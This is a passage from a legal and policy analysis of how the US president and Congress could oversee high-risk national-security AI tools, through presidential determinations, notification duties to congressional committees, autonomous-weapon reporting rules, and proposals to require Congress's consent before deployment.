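| Element | Covert action finding | AI determination | Cyber defence example |
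|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The authority the president is granting and its aims | A brief description of the tool | It disables servers that attack US networks |
| Necessity | Necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security | Necessary to promote national security | People respond too slowly to stop the attacks |
| Agencies | All that fund it or play a significant part | All that may use the tool | The NSA and the military's Cyber Command |
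| Outsiders | Whether any will take part | Not mentioned | The company that supplies the model |
| Legality | Can't authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute | Use wouldn't violate the Constitution or US law | Lawyers check the rules on attacking foreign servers |
| Risks | Not mentioned | Benefits outweigh risks | Stopping attacks matters more than occasional mistakes |

Deeks adapted her test for high-risk AI tools from the same statute. When officials decide whether a new step under an old finding is significant enough to report, they must consider the risk to life and the damage a leak could do to diplomatic relations. Her test uses almost the same words but adds damage to military relations.

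The proposed necessity test is weaker than the one for findings. A finding ties an operation to a particular objective, such as stopping shipments of missile parts, but a president could call almost any useful software necessary to promote national security. The law should also require the president to name the task he is approving the tool for.

The weighing of benefits and risks is the most valuable addition, but only if the document contains numbers. If the software disables 2,000 servers a year and picks the wrong one 0.5% of the time, it will disable about ten a year by mistake. To know what he is accepting, a president needs to read "about ten a year, possibly including a hospital's" rather than "low risk."

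Deeks also suggests banning uses of high-risk AI that have a "high likelihood" of influencing US political processes, public opinion, policies or media. The covert action statute already forbids actions "intended" to do so. Suppose the CIA makes a fake video of a foreign general taking a bribe, meaning to fool only his own soldiers, and American news sites pick it up within hours. The existing ban wouldn't apply, but Deeks's probably would.

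The word "policies" causes a problem in a law on AI. The existing ban covers only covert action, which doesn't include spying or analysis. But Deeks's ban, read literally, would outlaw a high-risk tool that spies on an ally, because the tool's purpose is to inform American policy. Congress could fix this by exempting intelligence that agencies prepare for officials.

### The argument for a signature, step by step

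The case for the AI determination rests on five premises:

1. Some AI tools can start conflicts or cause other grave harm.
2. Elected leaders should take responsibility for risks of that size.
3. They can't do so for tools they don't know about.
4. A required signature forces officials to debate a tool and fixes who is responsible for it.
5. Existing law doesn't require one.

AI is not publicly known to have started a war, so the evidence for that danger is mostly hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks 2018) borrows a scenario in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet on their border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot immediately reacts to the shots. In a brief for the Australian government, included in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025), Deeks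 lists three ways such errors could arise: poor training, data tampering by an enemy, and two AI systems interacting in unintended ways. The evidence of other grave harm is stronger, since software like Maven already contributes to decisions that kill people.

Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. The argument for presidential approval depends on whether AI creates serious risks that wouldn't otherwise reach the president, not on whether it differs in kind. The president is likely to hear about the orders and meetings involved in sending an aircraft carrier somewhere, whereas an agency can put existing software to a dangerous new use with an update.

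Elected leaders may not need to answer personally for every grave risk. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, but few people would want the president to approve the Patriot's software. The president's approval makes most sense when a mistake could harm the whole country, for example by starting a war or losing an ally. The defence secretary may be the right person to answer for narrower risks, such as software that sometimes confuses two kinds of lorry.

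Leaders can't take responsibility for a tool they have never heard of, except in the formal sense that a president answers for everything the executive does. But hearing of it isn't enough. The Miller Center extract from Deeks's book quotes Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, on officials who must make decisions about technologies newer than their education: "Very few have the time, talent and taste to update their understandings." When Rozenshtein asked whether this kind of oversight could get inside the AI's black box, Deeks answered "probably not directly" (Rozenshtein and colleagues). A president can still learn what a tool does, how often it fails and what happens when it does, but someone has to give him that information.

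Whether requiring the president's signature leads to a real debate depends on who takes part. Deeks expects her law would lead the executive to set up a group of officials to draft determinations and check their legality, but the law wouldn't require one. At the same event, Lederman said the job of people in the intelligence agencies had become to "give the president the intel he wants or be fired". Officials who believe that will write few objections. Congress could require the determination to include any written objections, which would at least make them harder to hide.

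A president's signature would establish in advance who is responsible for the decision to adopt an AI tool. Similarly, the Miller Center extract notes that Volvo accepts responsibility in advance for accidents its self-driving cars cause, so nobody has to work out afterwards whether to blame the programmer, the data or the driver. The signature wouldn't excuse an officer who ignored a clear warning on the screen.

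The claim that existing law doesn't require the president's signature is mostly true. The president must sign a finding to approve covert action, but the legal definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities and activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. So the NSA doesn't need a finding for software that ranks intercepted calls, and the Pentagon doesn't need one to choose bombing targets with Maven. According to Best, defence officials have long described their secret work as "clandestine" rather than covert, meaning that the government could acknowledge it if someone discovered it. In 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace count as traditional military activities.

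The exception is AI that the CIA uses within a covert action. The Congressional Research Service (2019) confirms that the law applies to cyber capabilities when an agency uses them in a covert action, and the same should be true of AI. But the president would be approving the operation and wouldn't have to mention the software in the finding.

The argument for requiring the president's approval is strongest for tools that could draw the country into a conflict. For other tools, it shows that a senior official should sign off, but not necessarily the president.

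### Objections

A president may not have time to study every tool. The Pentagon has counted 378 AI uses and the CIA more than 300 projects. If one in 20 of these were high-risk, the president would have to sign about 34 determinations, or one every 11 days if he spread them over a year. That seems manageable, but if each tool got a new model every two months and every new model needed a signature, he would have to sign about four a week. A determination should therefore cover later versions as long as they pass the same tests.

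Deeks also suggests reducing the burden by letting Cabinet members sign for the tools their own departments use and send the determinations to their committees in Congress. Cabinet members would have more time than the president and probably know more about the tools. But the defence secretary may badly want the weapon he is judging, and other departments would lose their chance to object. A sensible division would have the president sign for tools that could start or widen a conflict and Cabinet members sign for the rest, with copies to the White House.

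One presidential signature may also take the place of many separate decisions. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that President Trump had signed a finding in 2018 that let the CIA conduct covert cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea without seeking White House approval for each one. Chesney (2020), in *The CIA, Covert Action and Operations in Cyberspace*, notes that the CIA reportedly carried out more than a dozen operations under the finding. An AI determination could become just as broad unless it expired. Reagan's yearly renewal would be a good model, because the authority would lapse if the president did nothing.

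General-purpose models make this problem worse because they have no single use for the president to approve. The 2018 finding had a similar problem. Earlier findings had focused on a specific objective, such as keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but this one covered a capability, according to the Yahoo story quoted in Hot Air's *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020). Patel adds that procedures like these assume separate, identifiable actions, while AI that supports commanders may run all day and night.

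The covert action statute offers a partial answer, because it lets a president approve a broad programme in a finding and then deal with each major new step separately. In the same way, he could sign one determination for a language model that summarises reports and a separate amendment before anyone used it to recommend targets. Agencies would have to notice when the use changed, which is difficult if millions of people can type anything into the model. But they could at least block unapproved uses in the software that connects the model to weapons or intelligence databases.

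Some presidents might prefer not to know about a tool, because if it kills the wrong people, a president who never approved it can blame the Pentagon. The rule on money is the best defence against this, because it gives officials their own reason to insist on a signature, as McMahon did. Deeks's short proposal doesn't mention such a rule, and Congress should add one. Otherwise an agency could quietly use a tool without a determination and call the omission a mistake.

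The constitutional objection is more serious. The president is commander in chief, and a law that stopped troops from using a working weapon until he signed a form could interfere with how he conducts a war. Supporters can reply that the Constitution gives Congress power over military spending and the rules that govern the armed forces, and that the determination leaves the decision to the president. Presidents have worked under the finding requirement for decades, but it exempts traditional military activities, and a determination requirement for targeting tools would not. Congress could reduce the conflict by copying the emergency rule, which would let the president approve a tool orally and sign within 48 hours.

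### Approving software that acts in seconds

Presidents have sometimes given approval long in advance. In the 1950s Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. A commander still had to judge whether Eisenhower's conditions were met, and could hold back if the situation looked wrong.

President Obama's 2012 *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* similarly required specific presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences", which included deaths, serious damage to property and significant retaliation against the United States. But if there was no time to ask him, the defence secretary could order an emergency response to an attack. The secretary had to determine that the response was necessary to prevent imminent loss of life or lasting national damage, that ordinary network defences would not be enough,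 and that significant consequences were unlikely. The response also had to be non-lethal and limited in size and duration.

This division is sensible because the president keeps the decisions most likely to lead to war and delegates the smaller, urgent ones. It would not work unchanged for software that responds within seconds, because the secretary would not have time to make a determination either. In the hospital case, the software would have to make that determination itself, and it would wrongly classify disabling the server as unlikely to hurt anyone.

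Trump cancelled Obama's policy in August 2018. Critics had called its approval process needlessly slow, according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*. A White House official later said the replacement gave more authority to "the people who need to actually make those decisions" (WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*). For the CIA, approval could take a year or more before the 2018 finding, which reportedly cut that to weeks. Chesney thinks the earlier delays strongly suggest that a change was needed, and he notes that the Yahoo story found no notable failures or abuses. He is probably right about the delays, but secret operations can fail without reporters learning of it.

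Approval that takes weeks is still far too slow for automated defence. If it takes ten minutes to reach the president, two hostile programs that take turns responding every two seconds can make 300 moves in that time. Deeks argues in *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024) that letting software use force at such speeds, for example against hypersonic missiles, may amount to letting a machine decide to start a war. Each country would have to determine under its own law whether a leader may delegate that decision.

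When software acts this quickly, the president can approve only its limits. For the cyber defence tool, he would need to specify what counts as an attack, what the software may do in response and which systems it must never touch. He should also decide how many times it may hit back before a person takes over. A limit of one would prevent the two programs from making 300 moves, but the software might then fail to stop a second attack. These instructions need to be more precise than Eisenhower's, because software may not recognise a situation that nobody foresaw.

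The brief in Erskine's report similarly recommends that senior leaders give clear instructions about whether autonomous systems may use force and under what standards. It also argues that adversaries may forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's, so governments should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people.

Advance approval also makes later reports more important. If the president authorises a tool in January and it disables 40 servers in March, he should be told about each case before deciding whether to renew the authority. A law could require the agency to tell the White House within an hour whenever the software hits a system outside its authorised limits.

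### What reaches the White House now

NSPM-11 requires very little of this. Its clearest reporting duty covers contract exceptions for companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Those reports go to the national security adviser and the president's science and technology adviser.

If a supplier keeps insisting on the right to switch off its model, and the Pentagon decides that it can't yet do without the company, the secretary must write to both advisers within 30 days. The public text doesn't require anyone to tell either adviser if the same model mistakes 50 homes for barracks. The dispute over Claude also reached Trump as a disagreement about a supplier's terms, not about the model's error rate.

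The White House also receives other documents, but they are about general methods. Four senior officials, including both advisers, review the joint strategy on AI risk. The standard testing methods go to the science and technology adviser and the national cyber director, but the White House memo doesn't require anyone to send those methods to the national security adviser. The memo also doesn't require agencies to send the test results to any of these officials.

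The memo doesn't require the president to approve a high-risk tool, or agencies to tell his advisers when they start using one. Agencies also no longer have to send the national security adviser the yearly inventory updates that NSM-25 required, unless the unpublished policy or the classified annex requires them. The president can ask about AI whenever generals bring him a war plan, but he has to know that the plan may involve it.

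President Trump could fill much of this gap without Congress. In Just Security, Deeks suggests that the executive branch set up its own review of high-risk AI, modelled on those that Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings and reportedly for offensive cyber operations. Trump could start by extending the 30-day reporting rule to every new tool that recommends targets, nominates people for detention or strikes back at foreign computers. A later president could cancel that rule, though, as Trump cancelled Obama's cyber policy and Biden's NSM-25.

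## Telling Congress

Several laws require officials to notify specific members or committees of Congress by a deadline, so Congress doesn't have to wait for the president to pass on what he learns. Officials must give this notice but don't need the members' agreement. Congress wrote most of these laws with troops, spies and hackers in mind, so they cover AI only when someone uses it in an activity that officials already have to report. A few newer laws name autonomous weapons.

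### The general duties

The table compares the main duties. Brookings (2020), a Washington research institute, summarised several of them in a reference sheet, but Congress has since widened the duty on military operations. The "defence committees" are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who must hear | Content | Exceptions and limits |
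|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | Troops enter hostilities, or enter a foreign country equipped for combat, without a declaration of war | 48 hours, then at least every six months | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Reasons, legal authority, likely scope and duration | Deployments only for supply, repair, replacement or training |
| Covert action | President signs a finding or makes a significant change | Before the action starts | Both intelligence committees | The finding | President may delay, but must then report "in a timely fashion" and explain why |
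| Covert action, limited form | President cites extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests | Before the action starts | Four party leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee | The finding, and reasons for limiting access | President must justify the limit again within 180 days |
| Other intelligence activities | Any activity, including significant planned ones and significant failures | None; committees must be "fully and currently informed" | Both intelligence committees | No set list | "Due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods |
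| Sensitive military operations (10 U.S.C. 130f) | Lethal or capture operations, self-defence, defence of partners, rescues | 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees | Written notice of the operation | Covert action has its own rules |
| Sensitive cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 395) | Risky operations against a country or terrorist group that the US isn't openly fighting | 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees | Written notice of the operation | Exercises in consenting countries; covert action |

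Congress first used the phrase "fully and currently informed" in 1946 to describe the new Atomic Energy Commission's duty to a joint committee. The duty it now describes is the only one in the table that covers ordinary intelligence work. But it has no deadline, and the agency decides which activities are significant enough to report.

Until 2018, the rule on military operations applied to US forces only outside a "declared theater of active armed conflict", according to the amendment history on CustomsMobile. Congress dropped that limit but excluded Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, then later removed those exclusions. The definition now covers a lethal operation by US forces or a foreign partner "that targets a specific individual or individuals". In the older version, those words limited only partners' operations. The current wording is ambiguous, and the Pentagon could argue that they also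 limit US operations, so that it has to give notice of a strike on a named commander but not of one on a warehouse.

The cyber rule applies to both attack and defence, according to PolicyRisk, a site that republishes federal law with summaries. It requires notice only if officials rate at least one danger, such as retaliation or effects on bystanders, as medium or high, or if the secretary of defense decides that notice is appropriate. Because the rule does not cover open hostilities, the 48-hour notices can stop during a war, when automated cyber tools are probably used most. The quarterly briefings on cyber operations that the Pentagon must give the defence committees partly make up for this.

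A neighbouring section, 396, may be the best existing model for AI because it deals with tools. The Pentagon must report to the defence committees every quarter on its legal reviews of cyber weapons, and must notify them within 48 hours of using an approved one. PolicyRisk notes that the secretary must notify them immediately if a capability leaks. Congress could write a similar section for software that recommends targets, but it should ask for test results as well as legal reviews.

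### Duties that name AI or autonomy

Three recent defence acts add duties connected with Directive 3000.09:

- The act for fiscal 2024 gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons. They cover weapons that senior officials have approved, weapons with waivers, and weapons still under review.
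- Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive, describing the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

These reports leave out any weapon that is exempt from senior review, because it needs neither an approval nor a waiver. Suppose the services buy 50 kinds of autonomous weapon in a year, of which 40 are exempt, nine get approval and one gets a waiver. The reports would cover ten of them. If the services had wrongly claimed exemptions for five of the 40, the committees could not tell from the reports. Congress could fix this fairly easily by asking for the exemption decisions, which the services already have to document.

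The waiver reports also depend on what the directive requires. If the Pentagon's rewrite requires senior review for fewer weapons, fewer will need waivers, and a committee could mistake the drop in reports for greater caution.

None of the three duties covers decision-support systems. Congress has asked for other reports on AI, but they are mostly about plans. For example, a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI must report to the defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report's subjects include rivals' pursuit of artificial general intelligence and the resources the Pentagon will need (Harper, 2025).

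The fiscal 2026 act required testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies and required officials to find systems that several agencies could share. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes four sections on AI in these agencies. Based on its descriptions, none requires an agency to tell Congress when it starts using a new tool.

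S.4615, the Senate's intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, would change that. Section 705 would require recurring reports to the intelligence committees on "any novel use of AI technology in advance of that technology's deployment", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress has never before received reports on intelligence AI tools before they were in use. Much of the requirement's effect would depend on how agencies interpret "novel". If the CIA has already reported that a language model drafts its analysis, the NSA could say that using its own drafting model is not novel, even if that model makes three times as many mistakes.

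Section 702 deals with targeting. The Director of National Intelligence would have 60 days after enactment to review policies on AI in intelligence that informs lethal strikes, 90 days to review the actual workflows, and 180 days to report to the intelligence committees. Under the bill's text, the report must identify each AI tool and its task, whether a person has to check the output before anyone else sees it, and whether users learn about the tool's limits, such as the date when its training data ends. Those are good questions, but the section requires only one report, which new models could soon make out of date.

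The bill's section on allies also has an unusually good list of what a notice should include. If the director restricts intelligence support to Israel, Ukraine or Taiwan, the committees would have to be told within 48 hours what changed, why, which kinds of information it affects, how long it should last and what the likely effects are. A notice that an agency had switched off a faulty AI tool could use almost the same list.

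The Senate committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May. The House committee's version focuses more on putting AI to use. According to the House Intelligence Committee's summary (2026), it would greatly increase funding for frontier models and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats and safety. The summary doesn't mention reports on novel uses.

Both chambers' plans rely on a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. Congress gave that officer tasks in the fiscal 2026 act, and S.4615 would also require the officer to track incidents. But in July it was unclear whether anyone held the post, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

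The negotiated defence bill of 8 December contains an intelligence authorisation act, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' table of contents for the bill. Negotiators may have changed the Senate's AI sections or dropped them, as they dropped the House's reforms on open-source intelligence the year before. None of the Senate's AI sections creates a duty unless it becomes law.

### Four cases

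**A target-ranking tool in an acknowledged war.** If the United States starts a war and uses Maven to rank targets, the president must send a War Powers report explaining the war, but the report doesn't have to explain the software. Notices of sensitive military operations may follow, but a notice can accurately state that a strike hit a warehouse and killed nine people without mentioning that software recommended the warehouse. In a large campaign, the Pentagon would have good reason to send one notice covering many strikes.

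The duties tied to Directive 3000.09 don't apply, because Maven isn't a weapon. Section 702 of the Senate's intelligence bill comes closer to applying, but it covers AI that the intelligence community uses, and Maven now belongs to the Pentagon's AI office. The director's report would probably describe the NGA's image analysis and could leave out the ranking. It would also go to the intelligence committees, although the armed services committees oversee the strikes. The twice-yearly reports in the House Armed Services Committee's draft would fit this case much better, if Congress enacts that requirement.

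Suppose the NSA adopts software that ranks intercepted calls, and material from the few ranked highest goes into the President's Daily Brief. This involves no troop movements or covert action, so only the duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" applies. The NSA must report the software if it is a "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The agency could reasonably say it isn't, because the software is an upgrade to the computer sorting it has done for decades.

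If the software ranks a call announcing an attack so low that no one reads it, the duty to report significant failures applies, but the agency has to discover the call first. The Senate bill wouldn't help much after the tool's first use. Its study on labelling concerns information that AI has "generated or materially modified", and ranking a call 40,000th does neither. It requires labels only for targeting. Its process for tracking incidents covers breaches of a system's security, so a ranking error by a secure system would not count.

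Suppose an uncrewed Navy patrol boat in a narrow strait mistakes a smuggler's speedboat for an attacker and opens fire. In an exchange that lasts eight minutes, a shore battery sinks the patrol boat, and then an American destroyer 60 kilometres away fires missiles at the battery.

The War Powers Resolution applies when "United States Armed Forces" enter "hostilities", but doesn't define hostilities. A government lawyer could argue that a boat with nobody aboard isn't "forces", so the president need not report until the destroyer fires. The resolution gives this argument some support, because its definition of introducing forces mentions assigning "members" of the armed forces. The better reading is that the boat counts, because it belongs to the Navy, sailors operate it, and it can start a war by firing at a foreign vessel even with no crew on board.

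Two administrations have used the low risk to Americans to narrow the meaning of "hostilities". In 2011 President Obama's lawyers said the air campaign in Libya didn't qualify, partly because there were no ground troops and little risk of American casualties. In 2025 President Trump's Justice Department told Congress that strikes on suspected drug boats didn't qualify either, partly because drones carried out most of them from beyond the boats' reach. Both presidents still sent a report within 48 hours, but the argument let them avoid the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorised fighting. If the argument is right, the limit will constrain presidents less as machines do more of the fighting.

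The rule on sensitive military operations is more useful here, since it covers self-defence. The defence committees should hear within 48 hours about the destroyer and probably about the patrol boat. But the notice might describe the boat's first shots as self-defence, because its software had classified the speedboat as an attacker. The notice might also be the first the committees hear of the boat, if its gun was exempt from senior review.

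The cyber rule in the U.S. Code requires notice "no later than 48 hours following such operation". That works for an attack that people plan and finish. But software that guards a network day and night and strikes back at attackers might count as a single operation that never ends, so the 48 hours would never start. Officials would also have to rate the risk without knowing which servers the software would disable. Congress could settle this by treating every strike on a foreign server as an operation, with one notice covering all strikes in the same two days. If the software disabled 40 servers in March, the committees would then get at most 16 notices and could see whether any of the servers belonged to a hospital.

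The same software would fall under different rules depending on which agency used it. The intelligence committees would receive the finding in advance if the CIA used it in secret against a foreign government, while the defence committees would hear afterwards if Cyber Command used it. The Senate Intelligence Committee has a similar complaint about space programmes, where barriers between secret military and secret intelligence programmes "impede oversight". Its answer is an annual briefing with officials from both sides and no restrictions on access. An AI briefing on the same terms would be more useful than several of the reports above.

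### How well notice has worked

The public mostly hears about notices to Congress that went wrong, since nobody announces the ones that arrive on time. The duties specific to AI are also too new to have much of a public record, but the record of the older duties includes many cautionary examples.

Congress has sometimes learned of secret activities months or years late. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding that ordered the CIA not to tell Congress about arms sales to Iran, and legislators learned of the sales from the press ten months later. The CIA began using brutal interrogation methods in August 2002 and told a few committee leaders the next month. It told the rest of the Senate committee in September 2006, just before the president revealed the programme publicly. In June 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told the committees about a plan to kill al-Qaeda leaders that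 the agency had kept from them since 2001. Officials may have thought they didn't need to mention the plan because it had never led to an operation. An agency could give the same reason for not reporting an AI tool that it was still testing.

Other notices gave little detail. In March 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, mentioned the mining of Nicaragua's harbours to the Senate Intelligence Committee in one sentence of a long briefing. The committee's chairman, Barry Goldwater, missed its meaning and complained furiously when he read about the mining in the press. An agency could bury a new use of AI in the same way, and a sentence such as "we have upgraded our targeting support software" would be harder to notice than one about mines.

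Presidents usually submit War Powers reports, but word them so that they have little legal effect. The Congressional Research Service counted 168 reports up to March 2017. Only one, on the rescue of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, cited the clause that starts the 60-day clock, and the fighting was over by the time it was submitted.

Legislators don't always read the reports they receive. In June 2017 President Trump told Congress in writing that about 645 American troops were in Niger. After four of them died in an ambush that October, several senators, including Lindsey Graham, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said they hadn't known about the deployment or its size. The troop figure was in a short letter, so a committee could easily miss a mention of a classifier in a 300-page annex.

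The best public evidence on how Congress is told about cyber operations concerns the rules for approving them. Trump replaced Obama's approval policy in August 2018, but legislators couldn't read the new one until early 2020, after they had demanded it in the defence act. For about a year and a half, the committees could be told that an operation had taken place without knowing who had the authority to approve it.

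More recently, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained in its report that it "has historically not received timely notice" when agencies declassify intelligence, and it ordered them to send notice immediately. Five Republican members also objected that Avril Haines, President Biden's director of national intelligence, didn't tell Congress about any adjustments to intelligence support for Israel after October 2023. The secretary of defense did notify Congress when he paused weapons shipments.

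The senators have a partisan interest in this comparison, but it is still useful. They say Congress had set detailed notification rules for military assistance but had trusted the director to be open about intelligence sharing. She already had a general duty to keep the committees informed. If the senators are right, Congress received notice only under the specific duty, which is a strong reason to name AI in the law.

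Committees often learn of a programme from its budget, so hidden spending on an AI tool also leaves them with one less way to discover that nobody reported the tool. The House's intelligence bill states that the amount of money missing from the budget documents agencies send to the committees "is significant", Federal News Network reports. The bill would require a full cost for every programme and activity.

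### Objections to telling Congress more

After the January 2026 raid that captured Maduro, Trump defended not informing Congress by saying that it tends to leak. Prosecutors say a soldier misused the secret, making more than $400,000 by betting on the raid's timing, according to Federal News Network. One case doesn't prove that legislators are discreet, but it suggests that estimates of the risk should count everyone who knows. If 500 people in the executive branch already know about a tool, telling eight members of Congress adds little risk, and telling 60 members and staff adds somewhat more.

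The details of an AI tool's weaknesses need more protection than the fact that it exists. A notice could give the tool's error rate and leave those details for a briefing in a secure room. Secrecy is a poor reason to tell nobody, especially since the law already has a procedure for leaks. If word of a sensitive military operation gets out, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees immediately and confirm it in writing within 48 hours, according to Civic Source's *Section 130f*.

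Most of the military's existing duties to report to Congress apply after the event, so they can't delay a strike. Advance notice of a new tool could cause delay if an agency waited for a reply, but it doesn't have to wait. Writing a two-page notice would also take little time compared with installing a targeting tool and training its users.

Congress knows that reports accumulate. S.4615 itself would repeal a batch of intelligence reporting requirements that the committee calls unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. Congress would do better to require few AI notices and have each one include numbers.

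Being unable to consult anyone is a bigger problem for members of Congress when the secret involves AI than it is for most secrets. In July 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he couldn't share the matter with his staff. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he wrote, adding that he felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. A senator told under the same restrictions that a model has "94% precision" can't ask anyone whether that figure came from a desert test range or a city.

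In Just Security, Deeks blames weak oversight on thin staffing, limited expertise and politics, and suggests a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security. Its experts could compare the Pentagon's tools with the CIA's, which no single committee does well now. But a new committee would need years to build expertise, and the existing ones would resist losing control over their agencies. A smaller change could come sooner. Whenever officials limit a notice about AI to a few leaders, the law could let each leader bring one cleared technical adviser. The Senate Intelligence Committee already values one-time access to selected military space programmes, so the idea wouldn't be new to the agencies.

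Officials can use a briefing to share blame with members of Congress who had no power over the program. When the press revealed the warrantless surveillance in December 2005, President George W. Bush replied that his administration had briefed leaders in Congress more than a dozen times. Rockefeller was one of those leaders, and his letter was the only proof that he had objected.

An administration could tell eight congressional leaders that a targeting tool "performs well", then cite their failure to object after a strike using the tool hits a clinic. A legislator can reduce this risk by asking for the tool's error rate in writing and recording any refusal. Congress could also require the agency to file members' written objections with the notice, so that a later investigator would find both. These records protect the member's reputation but don't stop the agency from using the tool. Whether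 notice achieves more depends on what Congress does next.

### What Congress can do once it knows

The Nicaraguan mining shows how much can follow when Congress learns of a covert operation. In April 1984, days after the press reported the mining, the Senate passed a nonbinding measure, 84 to 12, saying that no money should go to it. In October, Congress banned the CIA from spending money to support the rebels. Officials on the National Security Council's staff then looked for money elsewhere, which led to the Iran-Contra affair. A ban on spending is powerful, but Congress needs further notice to find out whether officials are obeying it.

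Committees usually start with smaller steps. They can hold a closed hearing, question the officer responsible for the tool and ask to see its test results. They can also withhold part of a budget until they get an answer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 act limited money for the Pentagon's project to link sensors and weapons across the services until the secretary provided a framework for measuring progress. A committee worried about a target-ranking tool could similarly limit funding for it until the Pentagon reported the tool's error rate.

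Congress can also legislate about a particular product or office. The same act barred the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but allowed case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research. It also barred the secretary from eliminating certain teams that test the Pentagon's systems by attacking them, unless he first gives Congress a certification. That provision is a useful model for protecting the people who test AI.

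All of these steps need a majority, or at least a willing chair. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has served on the Senate Intelligence Committee for more than 25 years, knew enough about certain secret activities to write two amendments to the fiscal 2027 bill addressing them. The committee voted nine to eight not to consider the amendments, saying he had missed a deadline. Wyden says the majority also denied him the chance to discuss the activities. He and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, voted against the bill and could tell the public only that they were deeply concerned.

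Even full public knowledge may not lead Congress to act. The negotiated defence bill authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). Every member had known about the war for nine months, so lack of notice can't explain the omission.

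## Requiring the consent of Congress before deployment

A notice law requires an agency to tell Congress about a tool, but the agency may use it even if nobody replies. A consent law bars the agency from using the tool until Congress votes to allow it, so the agency can't go ahead if Congress is too busy or divided to act.

Requiring consent also goes further than the AI determination that Deeks proposes, because Congress would make each deployment decision itself. Her plan is a framework statute, a law that sets the procedure for a class of decisions but leaves each decision to the executive.

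### A ban first, then exceptions

The most developed version of this idea comes from O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI. Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice that goes into building an AI system, and O'Keefe thinks it would be unwise to trust the executive with all of them. He would have Congress judge particular systems, which is easier than writing rules for every possible one. His plan works like this:

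1. Congress names "Protected Use Cases", kinds of government work in which AI would be especially easy to abuse.
2. It bans AI in that work unless a statute expressly allows it. Officials who wilfully break the ban, and suppliers who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.
3. It approves some things in advance, including testing and probably "narrow" AI, meaning software that does one limited job.
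4. An agency builds and tests a prototype with generous funding, and asks the committees which tests they want.
5. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, the test results, the people who may use it and the changes they may make.
6. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and passes an ordinary law allowing that one deployment. Every other system stays under the ban.

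O'Keefe imagines software that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, finds possible crimes and recommends whom to prosecute. A law approving the software might limit its use to 200 trained investigators, allow security fixes but no new uses, and expire after two years. The law could also cancel the approval automatically if the agency ignored a safeguard.

The testing exemption could become a loophole, so O'Keefe wants Congress to define it carefully. For example, prosecutors might test the prototype on closed cases, but opening a new investigation because of its output would go beyond testing.

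The penalties may be weaker than they look. O'Keefe compares them to those in the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending money that Congress hasn't provided. No one is known to have been criminally convicted under that law, and the president's own Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The threat to suppliers may work better, because a company's lawyers will want to see the approval before the company delivers anything.

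### Why approval has to be a law

The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* rules out simpler arrangements, such as letting a committee approve each tool or letting either chamber block one. Lawyers call these legislative vetoes. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha remain in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House overturned their decision under a statute that allowed either chamber to do so. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal position in this way only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White, who dissented, said that nearly 200 statutes contained a legislative veto.

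Congress could instead let an agency use a tool unless a new law forbids it. But the president could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Arms sales work roughly this way. In 2019 Congress voted to stop several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed the measures, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

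If deployment requires Congress's consent, the tool's supporters must win the votes. Deployment is illegal until another law allows it, and 41 senators can usually block a law by refusing to end debate. The president would normally sign an approval he had asked for. If he vetoed it because he disliked the conditions, deployment would remain illegal.

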